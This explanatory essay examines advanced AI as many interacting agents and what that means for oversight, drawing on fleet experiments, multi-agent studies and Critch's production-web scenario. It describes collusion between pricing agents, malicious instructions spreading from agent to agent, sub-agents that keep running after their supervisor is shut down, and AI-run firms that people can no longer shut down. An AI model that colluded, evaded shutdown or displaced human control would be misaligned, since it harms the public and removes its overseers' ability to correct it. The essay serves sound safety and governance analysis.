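# Advanced AI as a population of interacting systems, and what that means for oversight and coordination

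## What does it mean to treat advanced AI as a population?

The population view is the claim that safety and governance should treat advanced AI as many interacting systems rather than as one agent. Much of the older writing on AI safety is about whether a single powerful system's goals match those of the people who built it. The population view focuses on how AI systems trade, delegate, compete and copy one another, among people and firms that do the same. A regulator who takes this view will not only test a model before release, as one concerned with a single system would, but will also want to know which systems can affect which, who owns them, and what happens when thousands of them react to the same event.

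In the first week of September 2026, OpenAI set AI agents to work on mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, found a "singularity" in the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, a point at which the equations break down. The agents worked in groups on different approaches. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), OpenAI's researchers carried useful ideas from group to group. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's own figures of 88 hours from the first launch to the solution and 2.7 million messages from the agents. That is eight or nine messages a second, and a person reading one message a second would need about a month without sleep to read them all.

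Someone overseeing that run could examine the model, since every agent ran on it and a bad disposition in it would appear in all of them. They could read the record of one running copy. They could watch the whole fleet and see which group's half-finished idea ended up in another group's proof. Or they could go to the company, which decided to start the run and could have stopped it.

A dispute over credit shows how much the choice matters. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at the rival company Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems and had put their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been able to draw on them. According to Willison, OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, but that it could not rule out that de-identified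 data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Good logs of the running copies could settle the first point, but not whether the data was used in training, which happened before any of the 10,000 agents existed. The company alone made the decision to launch, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium problems.

Anthropic sent agents through a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters to look for new enzyme systems, and announced the project's first result on 23 September 2026. Constantin (2026) writes in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the search ran for 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions without human input. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. They scored 3,564 candidate families and passed 19 reports to people. Anthropic thus treated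 the fleet as the unit of oversight. People oversaw its output after the agents had done nearly all the sifting, and the reviewing agents ran on the same model as the agents they reviewed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) mentions only high-level direction from its scientists.

### The basic terms

Six words carry most of the discussion, and everyday usage blurs several of them.

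| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network itself, a set of numerical weights that can run on many machines at once | Claude Mythos 5, which powered the enzyme search |
| Instance | One running copy of a model, with its own task and context | One of the thousands of copies at work on Navier–Stokes |
| Agent | An AI system that plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats, with little step-by-step human direction | A coding assistant that edits a program, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again |
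| Principal | The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts | The insurer whose agent processes a claim |
| Multi-agent system | Two or more agents linked so that each can affect what the others do or know | Two colleagues' scheduling agents that write to the same calendar |
| AI ecosystem | The AI systems, people, firms and shared infrastructure that affect one another | An online marketplace with its buyers, sellers, their agents and the payment system |

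The entries for agent, instance, principal and multi-agent system closely follow Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government. They count a system as an agent only if it has a loop of planning, acting and observing. Besides a model, this requires a layer of software, the "harness", that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in, and further software that supplies tools and memory. They interpret links between agents broadly, including both messages and files that one agent writes and another reads. A thousand instances that share no files, messages or markets are not a multi-agent system.

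Even with the terms defined, AI systems are hard to count. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a scenario set in 2030 in which a householder lets an AI agent speed up the home internet. The agent spawns seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and works alongside a swarm of small, cheap agents and the household's voice assistant. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's. The number of AI actors in this scenario depends on why someone is counting. Someone trying to correct a recurring fault in the model would count the original and its seventeen copies as one, while someone reconstructing who authorised the connection would count them as eighteen and find that some of the other agents involved no longer exist.

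Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties each action to a human principal. "Thick" identification sorts the AI systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the unit that misbehaved can be penalized. Banks already do something like thin identification when they check who is behind an account. Thick identification has no such precedent, because an AI system's goals need not correspond to a model, an instance or a conversation.

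### Four scales

"Many systems" can mean at least four things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Copies of one model are the simplest case. They may work for thousands of principals who have never heard of each other, and they may exchange no information, but they share the same faults. Reid and colleagues point out that one flaw in a common specification can repeat identically across a whole population, which has no real equivalent among human workers, who think for themselves.

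A fleet under one owner is what OpenAI and Anthropic ran. The agents may share a model or mix several, but one organisation sets their goals and permissions and can, on paper, switch them all off. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls an agent together with all the agents acting under authority derived from it a "collection". Some members are sub-agents, often destroyed when their task ends; others are copies that persist in workflows of their own. One person's span of control then has to reach every member, though a single agent at machine speed already exceeds it. "On paper" matters here, because among the failures that Reid and colleagues list is a supervising agent that its owner shuts down while the sub-agents it created carry on running. (Whether a well-organised fleet could itself be a group agent, with goals of its own, is a question that bears mostly on legal responsibility.)

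Agents with different owners interact under looser conditions. A marketplace may set common rules and vouch for each participant, an arrangement that Reid and colleagues call federated governance. On the open internet, there may be neither. In both cases, each owner can inspect and stop only its own agents. If an owner discovers that its agent and another owner's agent have been making each other worse, it can intervene in only one of them.

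The population can also be the whole economy of people, firms and AI, where the worry is the combined effect of many small changes. Reid and colleagues describe a process in which agents replace human judgement one task at a time, though they set it outside their scope. Each handover looks reasonable and stays well controlled, so there is no incident to report, but people still end up with less say over their own lives.

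The four scales do not always fit inside one another, since copies of one model can run in a single fleet or in every firm in a country. Evidence from one scale also often applies poorly to another. An experiment with twenty copies of one model, all controlled by one experimenter, may show a lot about fleets but very little about a market of rival firms.

### One power or several

In the long-standing single-agent picture, one system has one set of goals and great ability, and the question is what it would do. That is a sensible simplification for studying whether a system's goals are safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) added the question of how many such powers there would be. In a unipolar outcome, a single decision-making power, which Bostrom calls a singleton, stands at the top of the world order. In a multipolar outcome, several AI systems or their owners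 share power. Bostrom argues that the outcome depends largely on how quickly AI advances. If one project goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, rivals have no time to catch up and the leader may gain a decisive advantage. If the same progress takes decades, several projects will probably get there at about the same time. Bostrom saw risks in the multipolar outcome too, since competition could drive down wages and welfare, and a multipolar world could still become a singleton later.

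Bostrom's contrast between a singleton and a multipolar world depends on how many powers there are, whereas the population view concerns the number of AI systems. OpenAI's 10,000 agents answered to one company, and a singleton could run on a trillion agents. Two rival states with one giant system each would make a multipolar world with hardly any population of AIs. Showing that AI will consist of many agents therefore doesn't by itself show that power will stay dispersed.

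### Three claims that travel together

People who hold the population view usually believe that advanced AI will consist of many systems, that important harms arise from interactions between those systems, and that governance should address the interactions. Each of these beliefs can be true without the others.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the vision of a single vast mind "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They expect eight billion people to share the world with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. Related forecasts include Eric Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of bounded services, and patchwork AGI, in which general intelligence first appears in a network of agents, none of which is general alone.

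Current practice supports the forecast only in part. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding, where one agent commonly divides a job among several others. Later results in mathematics are a counterexample to the idea that harder problems need more agents. OpenAI released 372 further results on open problems in October 2026, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays the company's statement that almost all came from a single agent and a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). The Navier–Stokes run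 used about 130 billion, at least 6,500 times as many. The problems differ in difficulty, so the comparison is loose, but a better model can clearly do alone some of the work that seemed to need many agents.

The October results also show that the forecast can be right even when the diagnosis is wrong. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, so there were many instances, but nearly all the results involved only one agent. If something had gone wrong, the fault would most likely have been in the model, and testing one copy could have revealed it.

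The diagnosis concerns interaction failures, which are harms that arise from how systems affect one another and that testing each system alone cannot reveal. Reid and colleagues write that "individually safe agents do not necessarily compose into a safe system". For instance, one agent's mistake can become the next agent's trusted input and grow at every step. Two agents are enough for this to happen, and it can happen inside one company, so it requires neither a vast population nor a multipolar world. Reid and colleagues also concede that many of the failures they study are single-agent faults that interaction spreads or amplifies. The diagnosis therefore covers only some harms, and how large a share is an open question.

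Arguments for treating advanced AI as a population tend to move too quickly to prescriptions. Evans and colleagues want as much effort to go into institutions for agents, modeled on courts and markets, as into the agents themselves. They object that the main alignment method, correcting a model through human feedback, works like a parent correcting a child and cannot scale to billions of agents. Reid and colleagues argue that governance has to target the system because its failures cannot be broken down into the failures of individual agents. That conclusion also depends on the premise that people can intervene most effectively in the interactions between agents.

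The place where a harm arises is sometimes not the place to fix it. Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which agents talk one another into a shared wrong answer, and they trace one way this happens to a disposition in models trained to be agreeable. The harm arises between agents, but the developer who trains the model may be able to fix it for every fleet at once. The reverse is also possible. Even if every dangerous impulse began inside a single agent, controls on payments, permissions and messages between agents might still be the easiest place to catch it, so the case for those controls does not depend on the danger originating between agents.

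## Why might advanced AI be many systems rather than one?

Several different arguments for expecting advanced AI to consist of many systems support different kinds of population. It might be a large set of specialised services, many copies of one general system, a network of limited agents that have general capabilities only as a group, or a mixed society of people and machines. Evidence for one of these can be evidence against another. For example, the success of general-purpose models weakens the case for specialised services and strengthens the case for copies of one general system.

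### Specialised services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a model called comprehensive AI services, which starts from how people make AI. Researchers choose a problem, define a space of possible solutions, write an objective and run an optimiser. Drexler calls the resulting system, which does a particular task, a service. Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, explains that a service delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. A system that translates far better than any human would still be a service.

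AI services can take over the tasks that make up AI research, so AI then speeds up AI development without any system rewriting itself. Once a service can build new services, the collection can meet any new demand by training or assembling whatever it lacks. The collection is then generally intelligent as a whole, even if no single service is. Drexler concludes that a single agent with all these abilities would offer "no compelling value".

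Drexler's model of AI as a collection of services appealed partly because it seemed safer. The classic fear is that an agent with an open-ended goal will gather power, because power helps with almost any goal. Gathering power would do little to help a service complete a short, bounded task. A collection of services also need not behave like one agent with one goal, since its members can compete with and criticise one another. But Drexler did not call this world safe, since services could empower bad actors or make it easier for someone to build a dangerous general agent.

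Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, accepted that services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single superhuman system existed, but doubted that they would stay separate. Some work is hard to divide. Writing the comments required Ngo to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it along the way and draw on a lot of background knowledge, and it is hard to see where an idea-understanding service would end and an essay-writing service would begin. People also use the same faculties for most tasks, so if many services need those faculties, merging the services is more efficient. Something also has to combine the services, and an overseer that allocates them across long projects would need broad knowledge of the world and long-range plans, which would make it rather like the agent that Drexler hoped to avoid.

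Shah pointed out that in computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task from data had outperformed systems that people assembled from designed parts. Shah expected AI services to arrive first because they need less computing power, but expected single agents to later outperform them at most tasks.

Language models settled part of this dispute. Drexler had imagined separate systems for separate services, but by 2023 one kind of model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler granted that this weakened, though not decisively, the argument that a single general system would be needlessly complex, and that general agents might be easier to build than Drexler's 2019 model had suggested. But Drexler also argued that generality makes specialisation easier, because a company can give a general model a narrow role through further training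 or just through its instructions. Many current AI products fit this description. They are many systems in a different sense from the one Drexler first imagined, because services built on the same model share its faults even when they do different jobs.

The leading models still specialise, but only slightly. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares them on an index from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A buyer might reasonably use Astra for mathematics and Fable for programming, but both are general models that do both jobs, which is far from a world of narrow services.

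### Copies of one general system

In 2020 Ngo described another route to many systems, called collective AGI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do any task people routinely do.) A company that trains one such system will want to run many copies, since each does useful work. If the work produces knowledge, the copies will do better by sharing it. A group that cooperates can then achieve more than any member, and it may make sense to think of the whole group as the AGI. Ngo compares the group to humans as chimpanzees might see them. Millions of humans who learned from one another were able to take over the world, though no individual human was clever enough to do it alone.

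The members of a collective AGI are alike and general, so any of them can fill any role. Each might also have large-scale goals of its own, unlike a bounded service. A developer can correct a single system by retraining it on a new objective, but when many members contribute to one result, it is hard to tell whose behaviour to reward. Ngo thought a collective would probably be less single-minded than one system of equal intelligence, because its members' goals could conflict. But competition among the members could also make the collective behave dangerously, and Ngo left open whether a collective or a single system is riskier.

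The success of general models doesn't weaken this argument, because it is one of the argument's premises. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run is close to what Ngo described, and one company controlled every copy in it. Ngo also saw a limit to copying. Doubling the size of one person's brain would help far more than adding a second person, because the parts of a brain work together far more closely than two people can. If developers can enlarge a system for about the same cost as copying it, they have less reason to copy it.

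### A patchwork of limited agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that AGI may first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills. Under this patchwork AGI hypothesis, no single system has to be general at the start. The paper begins with the observation that single models are patchy and can reason at PhD level on hard problems, then make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. Agents built on these models also differ in their tools and in the software around them. Software that improves an agent in one field often makes it worse in others, so agents become specialists even when the underlying models are general.

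The economic premise is that a frontier model costs too much for the great majority of tasks, so businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less. Agents also need ways to find and use one another's skills. Shared protocols such as Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent provide these through common formats for connecting agents to tools and to each other. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

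One worked example is a financial report produced by four AI agents. Agent A coordinates the job and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to analyse trends in the figures against the market news, and agent A then writes the summary. The group can do financial analysis, although the example assumes that no single agent can.

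Much depends on that assumption, because the agents differ mostly in their tools. One agent with a search engine, a document reader and the ability to run code could attempt the whole report. Researchers have since tested whether a single agent does as well on a very similar task.

The transition to a patchwork AGI could be gradual, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if someone introduces a better coordinating agent. It might not need a coordinator at all, since agents could simply buy skills from one another. Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody would notice. A developer can test a single system for general intelligence, but a network has no obvious moment of arrival. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve, across enough fields to count as general, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. (They also propose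 safeguards for markets of agents, which belong with the question of how to monitor a population.)

Tomašev and colleagues support the claim that single agents are weak with a figure from 2025, when most models had a time horizon on software tasks of under three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. By March 2026 the three-hour figure was badly out of date. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's November update put models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week, with the length doubling roughly every 3.6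 months. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Single models are no longer weak, but their abilities are still uneven. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Faisal likewise reports that models do worse than people on work that calls for judgment and has no checkable answer.

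This supports the patchwork hypothesis less than it first appears to. A network fills a gap only if some member has the missing skill. If all the leading models are weak at judgment, connecting them will not supply it, and a person will have to. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it hired people for narrow tasks but set the objectives itself. But a network that needs people for judgment probably also needs them to set objectives.

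The argument from cost is stronger because it does not depend on frontier models being weak. A company has no reason to pay for the best model to sort its invoices. But cheap agents can come from the same suppliers as expensive ones, and the supply of models is concentrated. The three models that Lee places at the top of Epoch's overall index come from two companies. Reid and colleagues note that firms can now get agents through suites such as Microsoft Copilot Studio without building any, and that the big software suites bring agents to staff who did not seek them out. A market could therefore contain millions of differently named agents that run on a handful of models.

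### Intelligence as a social product

Evans and colleagues expect trillions of agents, and they base this forecast on history. They argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of group and did not require better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then put some of that intelligence into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy they helped run. Language models learn from the written record of all this, and Evans and colleagues infer that the next leap will come from richer societies of people and machines.

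Their second line of evidence comes from within single models. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Evans and colleagues report that in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B these steps often resemble a debate among several perspectives that question and correct one another, which they call a "society of thought". When they strengthened this conversational pattern, they found that it accounted for the models' advantage on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers was enough to increase the behaviour.

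This finding seems to support the forecast of a single system at least as well as the forecast of many. If one model can hold the debate in its own chain of thought, its owner may not need several models. All the perspectives in that debate share the same weights and serve the same principal, so a regulator would find one system.

The historical argument has a similar gap. Humans had to form groups to pool their intelligence because they could not enlarge their brains at will or copy what one person had learned directly into another. Developers can train a larger model and give one model the experience gathered from millions of uses. So although history shows that groups can be much more capable than their members, it doesn't show that groups will beat larger individuals when both are available.

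In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue for many systems because diverse groups search more widely and keep unpopular ideas alive for longer. For example, most researchers blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid for decades, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept pursuing the bacterial explanation, and in the 1980s they turned out to be right. A group can also have some members work cautiously while others speculate, and an individual would find it difficult to do both.

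These benefits depend on members approaching a problem differently, which copies of one model may not do. (Whether AI systems differ enough to serve as checks on one another is a separate question.) The argument is also mostly about what developers should build. Singer and Garzino Demo complain that companies instead train and market single models, that benchmarks rank single models, and that topping a leaderboard brings in money and staff. Their recommendation may be right, but the incentives they describe are evidence against the forecast.

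### When many agents beat one

Most of these arguments assume that a group of agents can do better than one agent with the same resources. The simplest case against that assumption comes from information theory. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, let Y stand for the correct answer, C for everything in a single agent's context, and M for the messages that agents in a team pass on. Since the agents produce M from C, the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the full context does:

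I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The lowest error rate achievable from the full context C is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable from the message M. An agent with the full context could always write the message itself and then do what the recipient would have done.

The result assumes an ideal reader, but real models lose track of material in long or noisy contexts. If a single agent is in effect working from a degraded version of C, the inequality no longer guarantees that it beats a team whose messages pick out the important parts. The proof also assumes that one agent can see everything. Rival companies will not pool their files for one agent to read, so the theorem is more relevant to a fleet of agents under one owner than to a market.

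Tran and Kiela tested the idea on questions that require linking several facts, using models from three families. They compared one agent with five team designs, including a chain of workers, a debate and an ensemble with a judge, and gave each the same budget of "thinking" tokens. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, where neither approach produced useful reasoning. The margins were often small. At 500 tokens, for example, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the debate 38.0%. A cautious conclusion is that the teams had no advantage, and that some earlier results in their favour came from giving them more thinking tokens.

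*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team on longer jobs in which agents use tools and respond to what happens. It tests 260 configurations across six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with matched computing budgets. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without checking them. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns and reviews the work. In a decentralised team, all the agents talk to one another. A hybrid team has a coordinator plus some direct contact between members.

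The table compares the best and worst teams on each benchmark with a single agent. The changes are relative, so +80.8% on financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | One agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
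| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Averaged over all tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but this average obscures important differences between tasks. Teams did much better at financial analysis, which can be split into parallel parts. One agent can read the news while another reads official filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these in turn and couldn't cover as much. This partly supports Tomašev and colleagues, who chose a similar example, though a single agent could still do some of the work.

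Planning in Minecraft, a game in which players craft objects from materials, is sequential. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup, an inventory check and the crafting to three different agents, although the lookup was instant and all the agents could already see the inventory. The team used its budget on coordinating a job that the single agent did in three steps.

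Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide. Teams gained a little on office tasks, where a single agent was already well above it, and barely gained on command-line tasks, where a single agent was below it. The study's statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance, although it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held out for testing. The teams had at most four agents, and the strongest models date from 2025.

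If the pattern holds, better models will let single agents do more of today's tasks well enough that teams aren't worth the trouble. OpenAI's October results in mathematics, nearly all from single agents, fit this pattern. But people will also set harder tasks as models improve, and some of those will split into parallel parts, as financial analysis does. The most likely outcome may be that some of the hardest tasks always call for teams, while single agents take over tasks that used to need them.

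Larger teams also run into crowding. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in web development, token use per agent fell as agents were added, reached its lowest point at around eight agents, and then rose. This result doesn't measure the quality of the work, and it covers only web development. OpenAI evidently found it worthwhile to run a thousand times that number of agents on one problem, where groups of them could try separate approaches.

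These experiments all test whether one owner should split one job among several agents. There is a simpler reason to expect many agents, even if splitting a job doesn't improve performance. A buyer and a seller have opposed interests and private information, so each will want its own agent even if a single shared agent would reach a better deal for both. This makes a population of agents with different owners quite likely, though those agents may run on the same model.

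### How far deployment has gone

In mid-2026 few ordinary organisations had built anything like the networks in these arguments. In their consultations, Reid and colleagues found two main uses of agents. Firms used agents internally for work that staff could review or software could check, such as code and research. Firms gave outward-facing agents narrow, repetitive jobs, such as turning submitted documents into structured data or answering customers from an approved handbook.

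Some of the outward-facing systems had several parts, but these seldom interacted much. Typically one agent read a query and passed the full original request to a specialist. Often only one agent was active at a time, which left little room for misunderstanding. The authors expected efficiency gains if firms eventually connected agents from different business functions. Startups have more appetite for risk, but most of the ones the authors knew of also sold tightly limited agents.

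The sample was small. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for the consultations and describe the result as a snapshot of a fast-moving field. The huge fleets of September 2026 came a few weeks after their report, but AI developers were running those on research problems with their own models, so they are little evidence of how an insurer or a bank uses agents. For ordinary firms, the evidence fits a condition that Tomašev and colleagues attach to their hypothesis, which is that the network stays sparse and a patchwork AGI is further off while agents remain costly to connect.

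AI systems are becoming connected without much planning. Assistants that serve different employees interact when they edit the same document or calendar. Consumers can run open-ended agents such as OpenClaw without a risk department's approval, and Reid and colleagues report that these agents have begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer services. The customer's agent and the company's agent then form a multi-agent system that neither owner planned.

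## How can well-behaved AI systems produce a bad outcome together?

Suppose that ten firms each leave an AI agent to decide whether to run a safety check before a software release. The firms share a lot of infrastructure, so a check at one firm helps them all. Each check costs the firm that runs it 3 and is worth 1 to every firm, including the one that paid. If k of the other nine firms run the check, the tenth firm gets

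- k + 1 − 3 = k − 2 if it also checks
- k if it skips

Skipping the check leaves a firm 2 better off whatever the others do, so an agent that serves its firm faithfully will skip it. All ten agents work this out, nobody checks, and every firm ends up with 0. If all ten had checked, each firm would have had 10 − 3 = 7.

A developer who tested any one of these agents would find nothing wrong with it, because it did what its owner would have wanted, given what the other nine were doing. Economists call this a public-goods game. Ten human managers would face the same temptation, so AI isn't the source of the problem. Agents may make it worse, because they will calculate the payoff every time, while some managers would have run the check out of habit or conscience. Agents might also make the problem easier to solve. If four firms sign a deal to check, each gets 4 − 3 = 1 instead of 0, and if the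 deal lapses as soon as anyone leaves, none of the four gains by leaving. But the six firms outside the deal each get 4 without checking, so every firm would rather others signed.

Whether the ten agents were well-behaved depends on what the term means. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call an agent aligned if it acts on its own principal's values and preferences, and they note that some writers use the word more broadly, for an agent that does good. An agent that cared equally about all ten firms would run the check, because the check creates benefits of 10 at a cost of 3, so the ten agents were not aligned in the broad sense. But a firm buying an agent will usually want one that puts the firm first, so the narrow sense fits most agents that firms are likely to buy.

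The result might also change if all ten agents are copies of one model. An agent could reason that the others, being identical, will choose whatever it chooses, so its choice is between 7 for everyone and 0 for everyone. Hammond and colleagues describe this reasoning, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. Philosophers disagree about whether it is sound. It could lead ten copies to run a safety check, but it could also lead them to keep their prices high.

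### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents by what the agents want and what people want from them. In miscoordination, the agents share a goal but fail to coordinate their actions. In conflict, their goals partly differ, and the outcome leaves at least one of them worse off than necessary, with no gain to the others. This definition covers wars, lawsuits and the ten firms. In collusion, the agents cooperate when people wanted them to compete.

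In one experiment on miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Untrained copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40. Each model would have driven correctly in its own country. The researchers deliberately chose conflicting rules, and the two cars could probably have avoided the problem if they had been able to exchange messages.

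For conflict, they cite GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a lake's fish, a common pasture or a limit on pollution. Of the fifteen models tested, even the best kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. When one agent started taking too much, others often took more as well. This only partly resembles the case of the ten firms, because an agent that empties the lake also loses its own future catch. Some of these collapses may simply have been bad planning, which newer models might avoid.

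The example of collusion comes from a real market. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Where two stations competed, adoption raised margins by 28%, and across all markets with more than one station it raised them by 9%. The algorithms apparently learned that undercutting a rival doesn't pay for long. Each served its own station well, at the expense of drivers. (Researchers have since looked for the same behaviour in language models.)

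Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But conflict and collusion may get worse as agents improve, because these problems come from the agents' incentives, and more capable agents act on their incentives more effectively.

They also list seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can lead to any of the three failures. The categories overlap, as they acknowledge.

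| Risk factor | What goes wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another needs and cannot, or will not, share it convincingly | A seller can't convince a buyer that a used car is sound, so a good car goes unsold |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or one connection changes what the whole group does | A tolerable error in one agent spreads to all the agents that rely on its output |
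| Selection pressures | Training or customers' choices favour harmful behaviour | Buyers keep choosing the agent that bargains most ruthlessly |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to one another create feedback loops | In 2011 two pricing bots on Amazon drove a biology textbook to $24 million |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make threats they can't take back | An automated system retaliates after a false alarm |
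| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Several models each carry out one innocent-looking step of a cyberattack |
| Multi-agent security | Links between agents give attackers new openings | A malicious instruction passes from agent to agent like a computer worm |

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that merges many published lists of AI risks, has adopted this scheme of three failures and seven factors to describe multi-agent risks. The scheme lists mechanisms but doesn't show how often they operate, and when Hammond and colleagues wrote, groups of advanced agents were still rare outside tightly controlled settings.

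### The production web

The ten firms choose only once, but the computer scientist Andrew Critch considered what happens when such pressure continues for years. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to separate that friend from the group.

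The post's main story is about a "production web". AI companies release software that can do a manager's job, and firms that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated firms close deals faster and begin to trade mostly with one another, in materials, construction, energy and manufacturing. One of them builds software that can do an engineer's job, including improving the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with generous payoffs. The firms switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, so regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Consumers get so many goods so cheaply that it is hard to bring a legal case against the companies. By the time people realise that the companies are working against humanity's long-term survival, everyone depends on them and nobody can shut them down. The companies eventually use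 up or destroy resources that people need but machines don't, including farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details. In the second version, engineering jobs are automated before management jobs. In the third, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the new companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries either follow or lose importance. The ending is the same each time. Changing one actor does little, because a firm that refuses to automate loses its business to one that does, and a country that keeps strict rules loses firms to countries that loosen theirs.

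A process this hard to divert probably has a control loop behind it, a mechanism that pushes events back on course when they stray. In the production web, that mechanism is the competitive pressure to produce. Slower producers, including people, lose out wherever they appear, so production keeps getting faster. Critch thinks that identifying the loop lets someone predict the general direction of events without knowing their order, and shows where to intervene. Critch endorses both giving every agent a strong preference against pushing people aside and reducing the competitive pressure itself, and adds that some processes of this type are good, such as competition among private bodies to supply better regulation.

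### Would faithful firms let it happen?

Several alignment researchers objected in the comments under Critch's post that the story contains an ordinary alignment failure. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices. An AI faithful to a company's shareholders could automate everything, join every profitable trade, and still give the proceeds to the shareholders or spend them on food and air. If the companies are using up the oxygen their shareholders breathe, the AI systems in charge are not doing what the shareholders want.

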